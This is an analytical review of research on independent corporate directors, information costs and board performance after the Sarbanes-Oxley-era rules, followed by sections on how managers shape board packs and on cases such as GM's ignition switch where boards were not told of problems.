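Analysts' forecasts show how well the market understands a company, but its directors may understand it much better or worse. Tung points out that independent directors have far better access to information than analysts. A drug company might keep the results of a trial secret for a month, leaving analysts to guess, while its directors read them in their board papers. The study would score this company as hard to understand even though its directors were well informed.

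The opposite mistake is more worrying. Managers who manipulate the accounts to meet analysts' forecasts every quarter will produce small forecast errors and close agreement among analysts, so their company will look easy to understand. Yet its directors may know less about its true condition than almost any other company's directors. Tung notes that even honest managers affect the scores, because they choose how much earnings guidance to give analysts. *Do Independent Directors Cause Improvements in Firm Transparency?* adds evidence that information asymmetry changed at companies affected by the board rules, so the index may not have been as fixed as the study assumes.

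Forecast errors also fail to separate information asymmetry from uncertainty, because analysts can be wrong about events that managers didn't foresee either. Using three measures gives some protection against the quirks of any one, but less against these objections, because all three come from the same analysts.

### The technology crash

Technology shares collapsed between 2000 and 2002, early in the period the study covers. Young technology companies were probably hard to understand, and many had high values of Q in 2000 that were bound to fall regardless of who sat on their boards.

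The draft shows how performance changed at noncompliant companies, divided into three groups by the information index. Return on assets did not fall in the group with low information costs but fell by five points in the group with high costs. Q rose by 8% in the low-cost group and fell by 23% in the high-cost group, and shareholder returns over the five years averaged 163% and 52%, respectively. Duchin and colleagues acknowledge that these figures alone cannot show the effect of independent directors, because they leave out companies that the rules did not force to change. If high-cost companies whose boards already complied did equally badly, the new directors were not the reason for the decline.

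The main regressions in the draft include compliant companies but do not fully remove this problem. They contain no separate term for information cost, only its product with the predicted change in the board. The model predicts some increase in independent directors even at the typical compliant company, so this product is larger at high-cost companies among both compliant and noncompliant firms. If the crash hurt high-cost companies more and directors had no effect, the equation could still produce a negative γ, with apparent gains at low-cost companies, apparent losses at high-cost ones and an average effect close to zero. Duchin and colleagues found this same pattern.

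The published paper controls for industry and company size, as Tung reports, which partly answers this objection. An industry control can account for software companies doing worse than railways, but not for obscure software companies doing worse than well-understood ones. The study also leaves out companies that went bankrupt or were bought between 2000 and 2005, because it requires figures from both years. The crash probably made such companies more common in some industries than in others.

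### Estimates too large to believe

In the draft, one extra independent director on a board of ten raises return on assets by 2.9 percentage points at a company that outsiders can easily get information about. The average return was about 15%, so that would increase operating profit by almost a fifth. The published estimate of 1.3 points is easier to believe, but it is still a large effect for one person working a few hundred hours a year.

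The draft's estimates are much larger for boards on which independent directors go from a minority to a majority. At a high-cost company, this change lowers return on assets by 17 percentage points, more than the average company's entire return, and lowers the five-year return to shareholders by 305.5 points. Shareholders cannot lose more than 100%, so a difference that large is possible only if the shares would otherwise have more than tripled.

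The method partly explains these figures. Noncompliant companies were only 24.8 percentage points more likely than compliant ones to switch to a majority-independent board. To estimate the effect of a switch, the method divides the difference in performance between the two groups by 0.248, which multiplies it by about four. The estimate therefore includes any effect of new directors at companies where control did not change, and of anything else that set noncompliant companies apart.

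Duchin and colleagues instead believe their estimates are much larger than earlier ones because endogeneity hid most of the effect in plain comparisons. In their draft, the estimated effect at companies that outsiders can easily learn about is about six times as large with the instrument as without it. But a faulty instrument could also enlarge the estimates, so one cannot tell from their size which explanation is right.

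### Whether the two groups were comparable

Duchin and colleagues describe noncompliant and compliant companies as fairly similar in 2000. Noncompliant companies had a return on assets of 15.4% and a Q of 2.4, compared with 14.9% and 2.2 for compliant companies. However, the noncompliant companies were worth $13.4 billion on average, against $8.4 billion for the others. Comparing changes between 2000 and 2005 removes constant differences between the groups, but not differences that would have changed anyway, for example if large companies lost the high share prices they had at the peak of the boom.

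Noncompliant companies had to replace people on their audit committees, which may also have affected their measured performance without changing how well the business ran. If the new members stopped managers from inflating earnings, return on assets would fall even though the company was no worse off. Tobin's Q and shareholder returns are less affected because they depend on share prices, although investors may mark down a company that reports lower earnings.

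The most serious published criticism is by Atanasov and Black (2021), in *The Trouble with Instruments*. They re-examined the study using only companies that had reasonable counterparts in the other group, and balanced the two groups' characteristics. Noncompliance then no longer significantly predicted how much a company's board would change, so it could not serve as an instrument. They also found that the two groups had not been moving in parallel before the rules took effect, in performance or in other important characteristics, so a later difference between them may just continue earlier trends.

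A likely reason for the first finding is that noncompliant boards began with far fewer independent directors. Investors and activists were pressing all companies to add more, and a board with 53% independent directors had more room to add them than one with 70%. Among companies that started at the same level, the audit committee rule may have made little extra difference. Dropping companies without counterparts also shrinks the sample, which makes relationships harder to detect. But the smaller sample does not make the instrument usable or explain the different trends.

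If Atanasov and Black are right, the large estimates are unreliable, and the study's best remaining evidence is the comparison without an instrument, where the effects have the same signs but are much smaller. Their dependence on information cost is statistically significant for Tobin's Q, but not for return on assets or shareholder returns.

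## Later tests, and whether the cost of information is fixed

If outside directors help only at companies they can easily learn about, the same pattern should appear in other parts of their work, such as keeping the accounts honest. Several researchers have tested this, mostly using the same US rules. Others have asked whether how hard it is to learn about a company is fixed, since new directors may press managers to disclose more, or managers may disclose more to attract them.

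### Earnings management and lawsuits

Earnings management means using the discretion in accounting rules to make profits look higher or steadier than they were. For example, a manager who assumes that nearly every customer will pay can raise this year's profit and lower next year's. Researchers cannot see such choices directly, so they usually study accruals, the difference between a company's profit and its cash flow. They estimate the normal accruals for such a company and treat a large departure from that estimate as a sign of manipulation.

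In *Does increased board independence reduce earnings management?*, Chen, Cheng and Wang (2015) tested whether the rules reduced earnings management. They studied 1,587 companies from 2000 to 2005, according to Singapore Management University's summary, *Enhanced board independence reduces earnings management*. On average, earnings management did not fall significantly at noncompliant companies compared with others, but it did at noncompliant companies where outsiders' cost of acquiring information was low. The results were similar for independent audit committees and with other measures of information cost and earnings management.

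This matches Duchin and colleagues' finding that outside directors improve performance at companies that are easy to understand. Duchin and colleagues also found harm at companies that are hard to understand, which is not part of Chen and colleagues' main result. The difference makes sense, because a director who cannot follow the accounts will miss a doubtful figure but won't make it worse, whereas one who cannot follow the business may vote down a good investment.

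Lawsuits give some evidence of harm as well as help. Malm and Mobbs (2016), in *Independent Directors and Corporate Litigation*, sorted suits against S&P 1500 companies into 14 types. Earlier researchers had focused on securities suits, which made up 4.7% of the 3,944 suits filed in 2010. After the rules, previously noncompliant companies faced fewer suits of several types relative to companies that already had majority-independent boards. The result held when Malm and Mobbs compared them with compliant companies of similar size and when they left out the financial crisis.

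But forcing companies to add independent directors made labor and product-liability suits more likely where company-specific knowledge mattered most. These disputes start inside the company, in how a factory treats its workers or tests a part, and an executive on the board is more likely than an outsider to hear about problems early. Finance suits also became more likely at companies with a lot of debt. Malm and Mobbs attribute this to directors favoring shareholders over lenders rather than to a lack of information.

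Lawsuits are a rough measure of what a board has missed, because they also depend on who is willing to sue. With 14 types of suit and several ways of dividing the companies, a few differences could arise by chance. Malm and Mobbs suggest that part of the overall fall in lawsuits came from the women whom noncompliant companies appointed, since earlier research found female executives to be more cautious. If so, less of the fall was due to independence itself.

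### Directors who live far from headquarters

A director's distance from headquarters measures information cost without relying on analysts. Alam, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Location of Directors Matter?*, used the home addresses of more than 4,000 directors and found that boards had a larger share of unaffiliated directors living nearby when the company required more information-gathering. Companies therefore seem to consider information cost when they choose directors, even though Duchin and colleagues found that it had little effect on how many independent directors they chose.

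When fewer unaffiliated directors lived nearby, boards tied the chief executive's dismissal more closely to the share price and paid him more in shares. An earlier draft, *Distance, Information Acquisition, and Monitoring by the Board of Directors* (2009), calls the share price "hard" information. A director can read it anywhere, but she has to be there in person to notice a chief engineer's hesitation about a new product. A distant board may therefore look tough because it has little information besides the share price, and it risks firing a good manager after a bad year for the industry.

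The effects of a director's distance from headquarters are easy to confuse with those of other characteristics. Alam, Chen and colleagues (2018) found that women on S&P 1500 boards tend to live much farther from headquarters than men do, so an apparent effect of a board's gender mix may partly be an effect of distance.

*Board Structure Mandates*, which uses home addresses from 1998 to 2006, shows that the Sarbanes-Oxley rules increased the distance between headquarters and the homes of directors on audit and other monitoring committees. The increase was especially large at noncompliant companies with few potential directors nearby. Companies where the distance grew most also had larger declines in the quality of their reported earnings. Accounts may therefore have got worse at some companies, even though Chen and colleagues found no significant change on average. But the local directors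 who left probably often had business ties to the company, so their replacements may have known less about it wherever they lived.

In a doctoral dissertation, *Evidence on the Value of Director Monitoring*, Bennett (2014) studied what happened when an airline opened a direct route between a director's home city and headquarters. The new route made directors 75% less likely to miss more than a quarter of a year's board meetings. But the company's value, measured by Tobin's Q, fell by 3%, equivalent to $322 million for the average company. It should have risen if easier access to information makes outside directors more useful. Companies also spent less on research, made fewer acquisitions and produced fewer patents.

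Bennett concludes that companies had already chosen about the right amount of monitoring and that the flight pushed them past it. But a small change near the best level should reduce Q very little, so a 3% loss from one director's easier journey is hard to believe. Airlines also choose routes for reasons connected with local business. Bennett argues that a growing local economy would raise Q, hiding part of the loss, but that doesn't rule out every other reason for opening a route. If the result is right, easier travel may have made directors better informed and managers more timid.

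### Whether new directors make a company more transparent

Duchin and colleagues gave each company one information-cost score for the whole period. In *Do Independent Directors Cause Improvements in Firm Transparency?* (2014), Armstrong, Core and Guay asked whether changing the board could change that cost. They had data on up to 1,849 companies and used the majority-independence rule, not the audit committee rule. Their instrument was the smallest share of seats that had to switch to independent directors for each board to comply. A board of five with two independent directors needed one more, or 20% of its seats, while a board of 20 with eight needed three more, or 15%.

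Between 2000 and 2004, the average proportion of independent directors rose from 40% to 58% at noncompliant companies and from 72% to 74% at the others. To see whether information asymmetry also changed, Armstrong and colleagues looked at the bid-ask spread, the gap between the price a dealer will pay for a share and the higher price at which he will sell it. If he buys at $19.98 and sells at $20.02, part of the four cents covers his costs, and the rest protects him from customers who know more than he does, such as a buyer who has heard that profits are about to jump.

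Dealers raise their prices after unexpected buying and lower them after unexpected selling, because the orders may come from someone with private information. Armstrong and colleagues used every trade in each month to estimate how strongly prices reacted, then averaged the monthly estimates over the six months around the end of each company's financial year. An 18-percentage-point rise in the share of independent directors reduced the part of the bid-ask spread that reflects this reaction by 6.3%.

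That effect is small compared with the general fall in spreads after US exchanges switched to decimal prices in 2001. By Armstrong and colleagues' averages, the information part of the spread fell by about 67% at compliant companies and 71% at noncompliant ones. They got the same result when they ranked companies against one another, which makes it less likely that the switch to decimal prices explains the difference between the two groups.

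They also compared 328 companies that had to follow the majority rule with 328 similar ones that were exempt because one owner held most of the votes. The exempt companies still had to obey the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Information asymmetry fell more at the companies subject to the rule, and more analysts began to follow them. This comparison is the best evidence that the board rule mattered, and not just the general tightening of regulation after Enron.

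In the main sample, managers of companies that had to add independent directors published earnings forecasts more often, and more analysts covered the companies. The quality of accruals did not improve significantly, which agrees with Chen and colleagues' average result.

Managers did not always become more open. Armstrong and colleagues treated managers as entrenched, meaning hard for the board to remove, if insiders owned at least 20% of the shares or many of the independent directors had joined under the current chief executive. At such companies, management forecasts became less precise after the change, and to some extent less frequent. For example, a manager might stop predicting earnings of $2.10 a share and say only that they will exceed $2. Other measures of transparency showed no such difference, perhaps because managers can change forecasts more easily than anything else.

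The result for share ownership fits poorly with Adams and Ferreira's later model, in which a chief executive who owns more of the company is more willing to inform an independent board. But shares also give managers votes that protect them from the board, and a manager who is vague in public may still be frank with directors.

Armstrong and colleagues expected smaller improvements at companies that were hard to understand, which they identified by characteristics such as size, age, research spending and share price volatility. They found only modest evidence of this. Of their measures, only the number of shareholders responded significantly more at companies that were easy to understand.

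The timing leaves some doubt about the cause. For most measures, more than half of the improvement came between 2000 and 2002, before companies had to comply. At companies that complied late, analyst coverage grew mainly before the board changed. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that these companies may have had to become more open to attract directors. Something else may also have made them more transparent, and companies chose when to comply.

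Companies can therefore probably lower their information costs somewhat, but a 6% change does not make an opaque company transparent. A change that small is also consistent with how rarely companies moved between Duchin and colleagues' easy and hard groups. Their fixed score is a tolerable approximation over five years. It would be riskier to assume that whenever independent boards and transparency go together, the transparency came first.

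### What public disclosure does for directors

Like analysts' forecasts, the bid-ask spread reflects what investors know, not what directors know. For example, it may narrow when a company starts publishing monthly sales figures that its directors already had.

Armstrong and colleagues argue that public information still helps directors, because managers are unlikely to give them private information that would damage the managers themselves. Public statements are harder to distort, since regulators can punish false ones and analysts and journalists look for mistakes. Public statements also make managers' private reports to the board more credible. For example, a chief executive who has told investors to expect earnings of $2 a share cannot easily show the board a budget that implies $1.50.

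This argument, like Gordon's about share prices, works better for performance than for controls. A public forecast also gives managers a target that they may manipulate the accounts to reach. The evidence is more encouraging for companies that also had to make their audit committees independent. Their information asymmetry fell further and they paid their auditors more, so their directors may have been getting more information from a source outside management.

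### Companies that complied mainly on paper

The exchanges specified how much of the board had to be independent, but companies still chose the directors. Wintoki and Xi, in *Friendly directors and the cost of regulatory compliance*, examined 13,547 annual observations of companies from 2000 to 2010. At noncompliant companies, the percentage of directors who were independent but had social or professional connections to the chief executive rose by about six percentage points. By 2010 these companies had twice as many such directors as before the Act. The increase was greatest at small, young companies covered by few analysts.

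Profitability did not fall at the companies that added these directors. Wintoki and Xi think the appointments were a sensible way to limit the cost of the rules, because a chief executive will confide in someone he knows. Their argument is close to Adams and Ferreira's case for a friendly board. But a lack of measurable harm does not show that these directors were useful, and it is hard to tell whether they monitored management.

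Such choices weaken the reforms as a natural experiment, because the rules required companies to change their boards but let them choose how and when. Di Meo, García Osma and Grande-Herrera (2021), in *Race to board independence*, divided noncompliant companies into two groups. "Serious" compliers acted in 2001 or 2002 and removed directors who were not independent. "Label" compliers waited until 2003 or 2004, kept those directors and enlarged the board. Financial reporting improved at the serious compliers and got worse at the label compliers. Directors who gained seats during the rush to comply were later more likely to lose them.

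The labels may describe companies that were already different. The exchanges did not propose the majority rule until the second half of 2002, so a company that met it in 2001 probably did so for other reasons. Other evidence contradicts the idea that enlarging the board is a weak form of compliance. *The effect of increases in board independence on financial reporting quality*, which compares boards in 2001 and 2008, links larger boards to better reporting. Armstrong and colleagues found that information asymmetry fell more at companies that enlarged their boards than at those that shrank them. New directors may ask for explanations that the remaining directors no longer ask for.

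Rules in Singapore and Vietnam also had little effect on companies that complied only because they had to. In 2012 both countries introduced requirements that at least a third of directors be independent. Amin and Cumming, in *Regulatory reforms, board independence and earnings quality*, found no significant effect on earnings management at companies forced to comply. Earnings management fell at companies that had met the requirement voluntarily and had better-educated independent directors who had served for around five to nine years. Amin and Cumming suspect that controlling shareholders and powerful chief executives won over the directors they were forced to appoint. Their test does not separate companies by information cost, so it does not show whether the quota had little effect because the new directors lacked information.

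### Company performance

No later study appears to have reproduced both the gains and the losses in company performance that Duchin and colleagues found. Tests from 2021 onward have mostly concerned the quality of accounts. Kay and Vojtech (2015), in *Corporate Governance Responses to Director Rule Changes*, note that earlier studies generally found that the reforms' effect on value and performance depended on a company's size, complexity and opportunities for growth. Those studies support the idea that one type of board does not suit every company, but most used the same reforms, so they are not fully independent confirmation.

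Kay and Vojtech's own data include many smaller companies. Companies that had to make at least two of four changes to their boards and committees did not perform better than the rest, and they did not pay their chief executives less or replace them faster. Their debt rose by about one percentage point relative to other companies, and their chief executives' shareholdings fell by 0.7 points. Kay and Vojtech conclude that companies had already found a workable mix of controls and adjusted the others when the law changed one. An average effect of zero could also mean that gains at some companies offset losses at others, as Duchin and colleagues argued, and Kay and Vojtech's main comparison does not show which explanation is right.

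Donald Bowen found that the changes did harm. In *Were Non-Independent Boards Really Captured Before Sarbanes-Oxley?*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, he compared companies that had to replace directors with companies that could comply by reclassifying the ones they had. For example, the new definition of independence might have allowed a company to relabel an executive who had retired four years earlier. The companies that only relabeled directors performed significantly better afterward, and the share of their investment that went to research and acquisitions was 28.3% higher.

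Bowen infers that the original boards had been well chosen and that the departing directors' knowledge of the business was valuable. His comparison is fairer than most because neither group complied at first, but it assumes that chance decided which companies had directors they could relabel. He argues that it effectively did, but a company with a long-retired executive on its board may differ in other ways from one whose board includes its current finance chief. In a survey, Masulis takes a more favorable view of independent directors and cites recent evidence that they affect performance, but warns that the usual measure of independence has major limitations. Bowen's relabeled directors illustrate that problem, since they became independent in the data without any change in their knowledge or loyalties.

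## How chief executives choose and frame what the board sees

Most important matters reach the directors in some form, but the chief executive and other managers decide how much to say about each one, when to raise it and what to compare it with. Those decisions can change how directors vote even if everything in the board pack is true.

### From a business unit to the boardroom

Suppose a retailer's online division wants $40 million for an automated warehouse. An analyst in the division writes the first draft of the board paper. She estimates that the warehouse will pay for itself in five years if online orders grow by 10% a year, but in nine years if they grow by 6%, as they did last year. She adds that the same machinery broke down twice at another company.

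The analyst may leave out something important because she doesn't know what the directors need. She doesn't mention the warehouse foreman's doubts about the machinery because nobody told her to ask him. Someone who writes a board paper without a brief has to guess or copy the last paper. Pantelides (2026), in *Effective board reporting*, found that management gets a clear, detailed brief at only 56% of organisations, and inconsistent or conflicting signals at 31%. The Chartered Governance Institute UK & Ireland published her guide jointly with Board Intelligence, which sells software for preparing board papers.

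The head of the division edits the draft next. He has promised 10% growth, so he makes that the main forecast and moves the 6% case to an appendix. The finance chief wants a shorter paper and replaces the two breakdowns with the phrase "moderate implementation risk". Both can defend their changes, but a director who reads only the first page will not learn that the plan depends on much faster growth than last year's.

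The corporate secretary, who organises board meetings and keeps their records, might catch this. Some secretaries can send back any paper, whoever wrote it. But one participant in Pantelides's roundtables said that their team puts papers in the board pack without reviewing them, and that the executives responsible for checking them generally lack the time.

Someone must also put the warehouse on the agenda. A report by Board Intelligence and the Society for Corporate Governance, a US professional body, found that corporate secretaries prepare the agenda at 59% of organisations and that more than half of organisations set it at least four weeks ahead (Governance Intelligence, *Directors are drowning in board papers but governance teams are fighting back*, 2026). Morrison's summary of the report, *Directors Want Less Volume, More Insight* (2026), quotes a secretary who insists that "nothing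 gets on the agenda" without his or her approval. But a secretary is an employee, and Pantelides found that secretaries depend on the chief executive and the chair for support when they enforce standards.

A chief executive who wants to avoid a discussion can say that the figures need more work, which is nearly always true. He may also be able to split a project into stages small enough to approve himself, so that the company has spent most of the money before the directors vote on the last one. Or he can bring the whole proposal to the board a week before the supplier's offer expires, when asking for another study would risk losing the deal.

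If the warehouse item comes at the end of a long day, directors may be tired, and earlier items may have used up its time. If managers present slides for 30 minutes of a 40-minute slot, ten directors have an average of one minute each to speak. A governance professional in Morrison's summary advises presenters to stop after 20 minutes.

Finally, management chooses which options to present. A board paper might offer a $40 million warehouse, a $60 million one and no investment at all, which makes the $40 million one look moderate, but leave out renting space for two years to see whether orders grow. NACD's *Board Packs* (2024), a report by the National Association of Corporate Directors and Board Intelligence, includes "Were any other options considered?" among the questions that a good paper answers before directors ask. If a director suggests renting, she will probably have to rely on the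 same managers to estimate its cost.

### When silence gives bad news away

Directors can sometimes work out what managers have left out. Suppose the retailer has tested the machinery and scored it from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely. The directors know about the test, and managers can withhold the score but cannot falsify it. If managers revealed only scores above 50, directors would assume that a withheld score was about 25, so a manager with a score of 40 would do better to reveal it. Directors would then assume that a withheld score was even lower, so a manager with a score of 30 would reveal it too, and so on until no manager gained by staying silent. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981, and economists call the process unravelling.

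Managers have a reason to reveal poor scores only if directors know that the scores exist and treat silence as bad news. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that managers can safely hide poor results if directors aren't sure whether there are any results to hide. Suppose machinery test scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and directors think there is a 75% chance that managers have run the test. Managers will then reveal scores above about 33 and hide those below. Half of the managers who say nothing have no score, and their machinery would score 50 on average. The other half are hiding scores that average about 17. Directors can't tell the two groups apart, so they assume a score of about 33 for any manager who says nothing, and a manager whose score is 10 looks much better by keeping quiet.

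Managers stay silent about scores below 100 × √u / (1 + √u), where u is the probability that they have no result. This threshold falls from 33 when u is 25% to 17 when u is 4%, so managers can still hide the worst results even if directors are almost certain that a test took place.

Fixed dates for regular reports reduce this uncertainty, and 89% of organisations have an annual board calendar or work plan, according to Morrison's summary. But a calendar doesn't help directors get an engineer's memo that none of them knows about.

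### Steering a board with an honest report

Managers can influence a board even if they report everything they find, because they often choose what to look for. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates this with a prosecutor who designs an investigation and must give the judge its full results. The same reasoning applies to a chief executive and a board.

Suppose 30 of every 100 projects are good, and directors approve a project if it is at least 50% likely to be good. This is the right rule if a good project earns as much as a bad one loses. Without a report, the directors would reject every project. With a perfect report, they would approve the 30 good ones.

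The chief executive wants the board to approve as many projects as possible. He chooses a test that all 30 good projects pass, along with 30 of the 70 bad ones. For a warehouse, this might mean testing the machinery in a quiet month. The board approves the 60 projects that pass, half of which are bad.

The directors know how easy the chief executive's test is and see its true result, so he has not deceived anyone. They approve a project that passes because it is exactly 50% likely to be good, which meets their own rule for approval. If the test were any easier, they would reject every project. For example, if half of the bad projects passed, a project that passed would be only 46% likely to be good.

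This report leaves shareholders no better off than if the board had rejected every project unread, because the gains from 30 good projects cancel the losses from 30 bad ones. Directors can still fully trust a failing result, because only bad projects fail the test.

A board that demands more certainty gets a more useful report:

| Probability of a good project that the board requires | Bad projects that pass | Projects approved, out of 100 | Approved projects that are bad |
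|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 in 7 | 60 | 50% |
| 60% | 2 in 7 | 50 | 40% |
| 75% | 1 in 7 | 40 | 25% |

The demanding board still approves all 30 good projects, because the chief executive makes the test strict enough to satisfy the board. In practice there may be no affordable test that precise, and a very demanding board would then reject good projects too.

*How CEO-Friendly Should Boards With Limited Attention Be?* (Gregor and Michaeli, 2021) applies this idea to boards that can also investigate for themselves. In its model, a project is very bad, mildly bad or good. The chief executive enjoys running a bigger company, so he wants the mildly bad projects as well as the good ones. Investigating takes directors time, and learning more takes more time. He therefore makes his report just precise enough that they don't investigate. He reveals which projects are very bad, because he doesn't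 want those either, but doesn't distinguish some or all of the mildly bad ones from the good ones.

The directors in this model never investigate, but their ability to do so helps shareholders, because the chief executive would otherwise give them a vaguer report. So a board that never orders its own study isn't necessarily passive. However, directors who sit on several boards have less time to investigate, and Gregor and Michaeli predict that companies in young industries with such directors will have lower returns on investment.

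Gregor and Michaeli also find that the chief executive gives a less friendly board a more informative report. In their model, the chief executive decides what to find out, knowing that the board will see all of it. This finding is compatible with Adams and Ferreira's, in which the chief executive may tell an independent board nothing, because their chief executive already has the information and decides whether to share it. A less friendly board may therefore get more informative studies from management but hear less of what management already knows.

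In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the person who designs the report cannot distort or conceal the result. Their model therefore fits a consultant's report with fixed terms of reference better than a paper that several executives edit after they know the answer. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* relaxes this assumption by giving the designer some chance of replacing the report's message. Suppose managers have a 20% chance of being able to turn any failure in the warehouse example into a pass. That lets through 14 of the 70 bad projects. If the test itself passes two in seven of the other 56, another 16 get through, and the board again approves 60 projects.

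If the chance of tampering is more than three in seven, more than 30 bad projects pass, however strict the test is. The directors then no longer find a pass persuasive, so they reject every project. Managers can therefore gain by letting someone else write the report, even if they would like to rewrite it themselves.

### What surveys of board packs find

Pantelides puts the average board pack at 220 pages in 2025, up 27% since 2019. She estimates that a director would need seven to 20 hours to read one, but reports anecdotally that directors spend about four, or just over a minute a page. In her data, 63% of respondents were not confident that their board had read and digested the whole pack. Governance Intelligence reports that directors can receive from 300 to more than 500 pages across board and committee meetings in a short period. Managers who put a warning deep in a pack have technically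 told the board, but may doubt that anyone will read it.

Packs also arrive late. Directors always get them five working days before a meeting at only 48% of the organisations Pantelides covers, and rarely or never at 17%. In Board Intelligence's *The state of board effectiveness in 2025*, 35% of US directors complained that papers came too late to review adequately. A chief executive may benefit if directors have no time to check his figures, but papers are often late because the people writing them underestimate how long a draft will take or wait for newer data.

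Directors also complain about the content of packs. In NACD's survey, only 13% of directors rated their packs extremely effective, and 59% had at least three concerns. Among Pantelides's respondents, 75% found the papers easy to read, but 54% thought their packs buried the key messages. The finding closest to selective reporting is from Board Intelligence's survey, in which 42% thought management was not upfront enough about bad news. That shows how many people suspect managers of playing down bad news, but not how often managers do it.

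Board Intelligence ran or co-sponsored all of these surveys and has an interest in their results, because it can sell more software if companies think their packs are poor. Much of Pantelides's data comes from people who chose to use a self-assessment tool, perhaps because they were already unhappy with their packs. None of the surveys compares a pack with what the managers knew when they wrote it.

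### Why someone has to select

Half of the organisations in Morrison's summary had heard from directors that board materials were too long, and nearly a third had heard that they were too detailed. Governance Intelligence gives the second figure as 43%, for what appears to be the same question.

Board packs have probably grown mostly for reasons other than hiding bad news. ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, attributes the growth largely to regulation in UK financial services: 92% of packs contained more regulatory and compliance reporting, and 88% contained more on risk. Some managers also include too much because they don't know what the board wants. One finance chief described this to Pantelides's researchers as "saturation bombing". Van Gaver's *In the boardroom, size matters* found that packs had grown but meeting time had not.

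Someone therefore has to choose what directors read, and a good summary can help them more than a complete record. A board that studied every maintenance log would have no time to discuss whether to close the factory. But a shorter pack also gives managers more control. A persistent director could find the retailer's 6% growth case in a 220-page pack, but not if she received only a one-page summary that left it out. She also cannot easily tell whether a summary is honest, because she doesn't see what the author cut.

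Boards can improve the selection by telling the people who write board papers what they want. Pantelides found that 49% of directors rated their packs good or excellent where authors received a clear brief, compared with 14% where they did not. Well-run companies may be better at both briefing authors and writing papers, so the brief probably accounts for only part of the gap. Directors also need to tell authors what was missing. Governance Intelligence reports that 88% of organisations ask directors about meeting materials in the annual board evaluation, but only 11% have a formal process for doing so at other times.

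Some governance staff now use AI tools to look for gaps in draft papers. Such a tool might flag that the warehouse proposal has no forecast for slow growth, but it cannot find the foreman's doubts if nobody has written them down.

### Who chairs the board

The chair usually has the final say on the agenda and runs the meeting. A chief executive who is also the chair can therefore decide what the board discusses, when and for how long. An independent chair can put the warehouse first on the agenda, refuse late papers, cut short a presentation and send the proposal back if it doesn't include renting. But she must still think of renting herself, and the chief executive may be the only person who can tell her which matters are urgent.

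Researchers have not found a consistent benefit from independent chairs. *Too Unsafe to Monitor?* examines how the chair's leadership affects monitoring by outside directors, and calls the evidence mixed on whether independent chairs or independent directors make boards better monitors. Cause and effect are as hard to separate for independent chairs as for independent directors. A board that watches its chief executive closely may feel safe making him chair as well, while a board that has lost confidence in him may take that role away.

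Whoever frames the figures may also influence how closely directors examine them. *Commanding board of director attention* (Tuggle, Sirmon and colleagues, 2010) analysed hundreds of transcripts of board meetings and found that how much attention directors pay to monitoring depends partly on how the company's performance compares with its past. A chief executive who compares this year's sales with a target he lowered in March, instead of with last year's sales, may make a decline look like a success and get fewer questions.

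Boards without an independent chair often have a lead director instead, whose influence over the agenda depends on the powers the company grants. In the Society for Corporate Governance's *Board Practices Quarterly*, 55% of companies with a lead director had a written description of the role, compared with 23% of those with a non-executive chair. If the description gives the lead director the right to approve the agenda, she can insist on including a topic. If it doesn't, she may have to ask the chief executive to add it. Either way, management has usually suggested the topics on the agenda, and the lead director can't see from it what management left off.

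### Before the meeting

Chief executives can also influence directors before meetings. An article on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Board Leadership, Meetings, and Committees* page recommends informal calls to update directors and to discuss with the chief executive topics that may not merit a place on the agenda. These calls give directors information sooner and let them ask basic questions without embarrassment. Morrison (2026), in *Survey Highlights Opportunities to Enhance Board Materials & Practices*, reports that only 22% of the 701 people in a Nasdaq survey held preparation sessions before meetings.

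Private calls also let a chief executive tell different directors different facts. He might discuss the machinery with a former banker and the payback period with a former engineer, so that neither hears about the problem they are best able to judge. If he then tells each of them that the others support the warehouse, a director with doubts may not raise them.

Chief executives may try harder to win over directors on more independent boards. In *Board Games* (1998), James Westphal surveyed chief executives and directors and found that chief executives did more to flatter and persuade directors after their boards became more independent. His evidence is old and self-reported, but it fits the logic of Adams and Ferreira's model. A chief executive has more reason to win directors over before a vote if they might overrule him.

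## Safety and compliance failures in which the board was not told

After a disaster, investigators can compare what employees knew with what the board heard, which is not possible with surveys of board packs. Staff or senior managers may not have passed the information on, or it may have reached the directors in a form that hid its importance. At General Motors (GM), warnings about a faulty ignition switch reached engineers and lawyers but went no higher. Executives at Wells Fargo removed a figure that directors had asked for. Boeing's board allegedly received no regular reports on aircraft safety. At the UK's Post Office, a critical review reached the chair of the board but not the other directors.

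### Why bad news thins out as it rises

A warning from a factory may have to pass through five managers before it reaches the board. If each has an 80% chance of passing it on, the warning has a 33% chance of reaching the board, even though none of the five is especially secretive. Managers have to leave most things out, but they treat good and bad news differently.

In an experiment published in 1970, the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser found that students passed on good news to another participant more readily than bad news, although they had caused neither. An employee whose bad news reflects on himself or his boss has more to fear than those students did. Frances Milliken and two colleagues interviewed 40 employees for a study published in 2003, and 85% remembered at least one time when they had felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. Many feared being seen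 as troublemakers or thought that speaking up would change nothing. Forty interviews are too few to give a reliable rate for employees in general.

Directors can also miss a serious problem when staff classify it as minor, because everyone further up can then follow the rules without ever mentioning it to the board. A public inquiry into the murder of babies at an English hospital reported in 2026 that staff had graded deaths too low in incident reports and had not recorded sudden deteriorations. According to Mondaq's *Thirlwall Inquiry Report*, a law firm's summary, this left the board without the information it needed.

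### General Motors and the ignition switch

The ignition switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other GM cars turned too easily. A knock to the key could shut off the engine, power steering and power brakes while the car was moving, and the airbags would then not inflate in a crash. GM began recalling the cars in February 2014. Insurance Journal's *GM Directors Off the Hook; Court Nixes Investors' Lawsuit Over Ignition Switch* (2015) reported that more than 100 deaths had been blamed on the switches.

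GM hired Anton Valukas, a former US attorney, to find out why the recall had taken so long. In *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas* (2014), he told a Senate committee that one engineer had approved a switch far below GM's own specification. By 2004 other engineers knew the switch could make a moving car stall, but they did not consider this a safety issue because they did not understand that the airbags would fail too. GM's committees therefore debated whether a repair was worth the cost.

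*Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (Valukas, 2014) found that GM told its dealers about the stalling in February 2005 but did not write to customers. Dealers were supposed to advise drivers to take unnecessary items off their key chains. In March, engineers presented two "best solutions" to a committee, and neither involved improving the switch.

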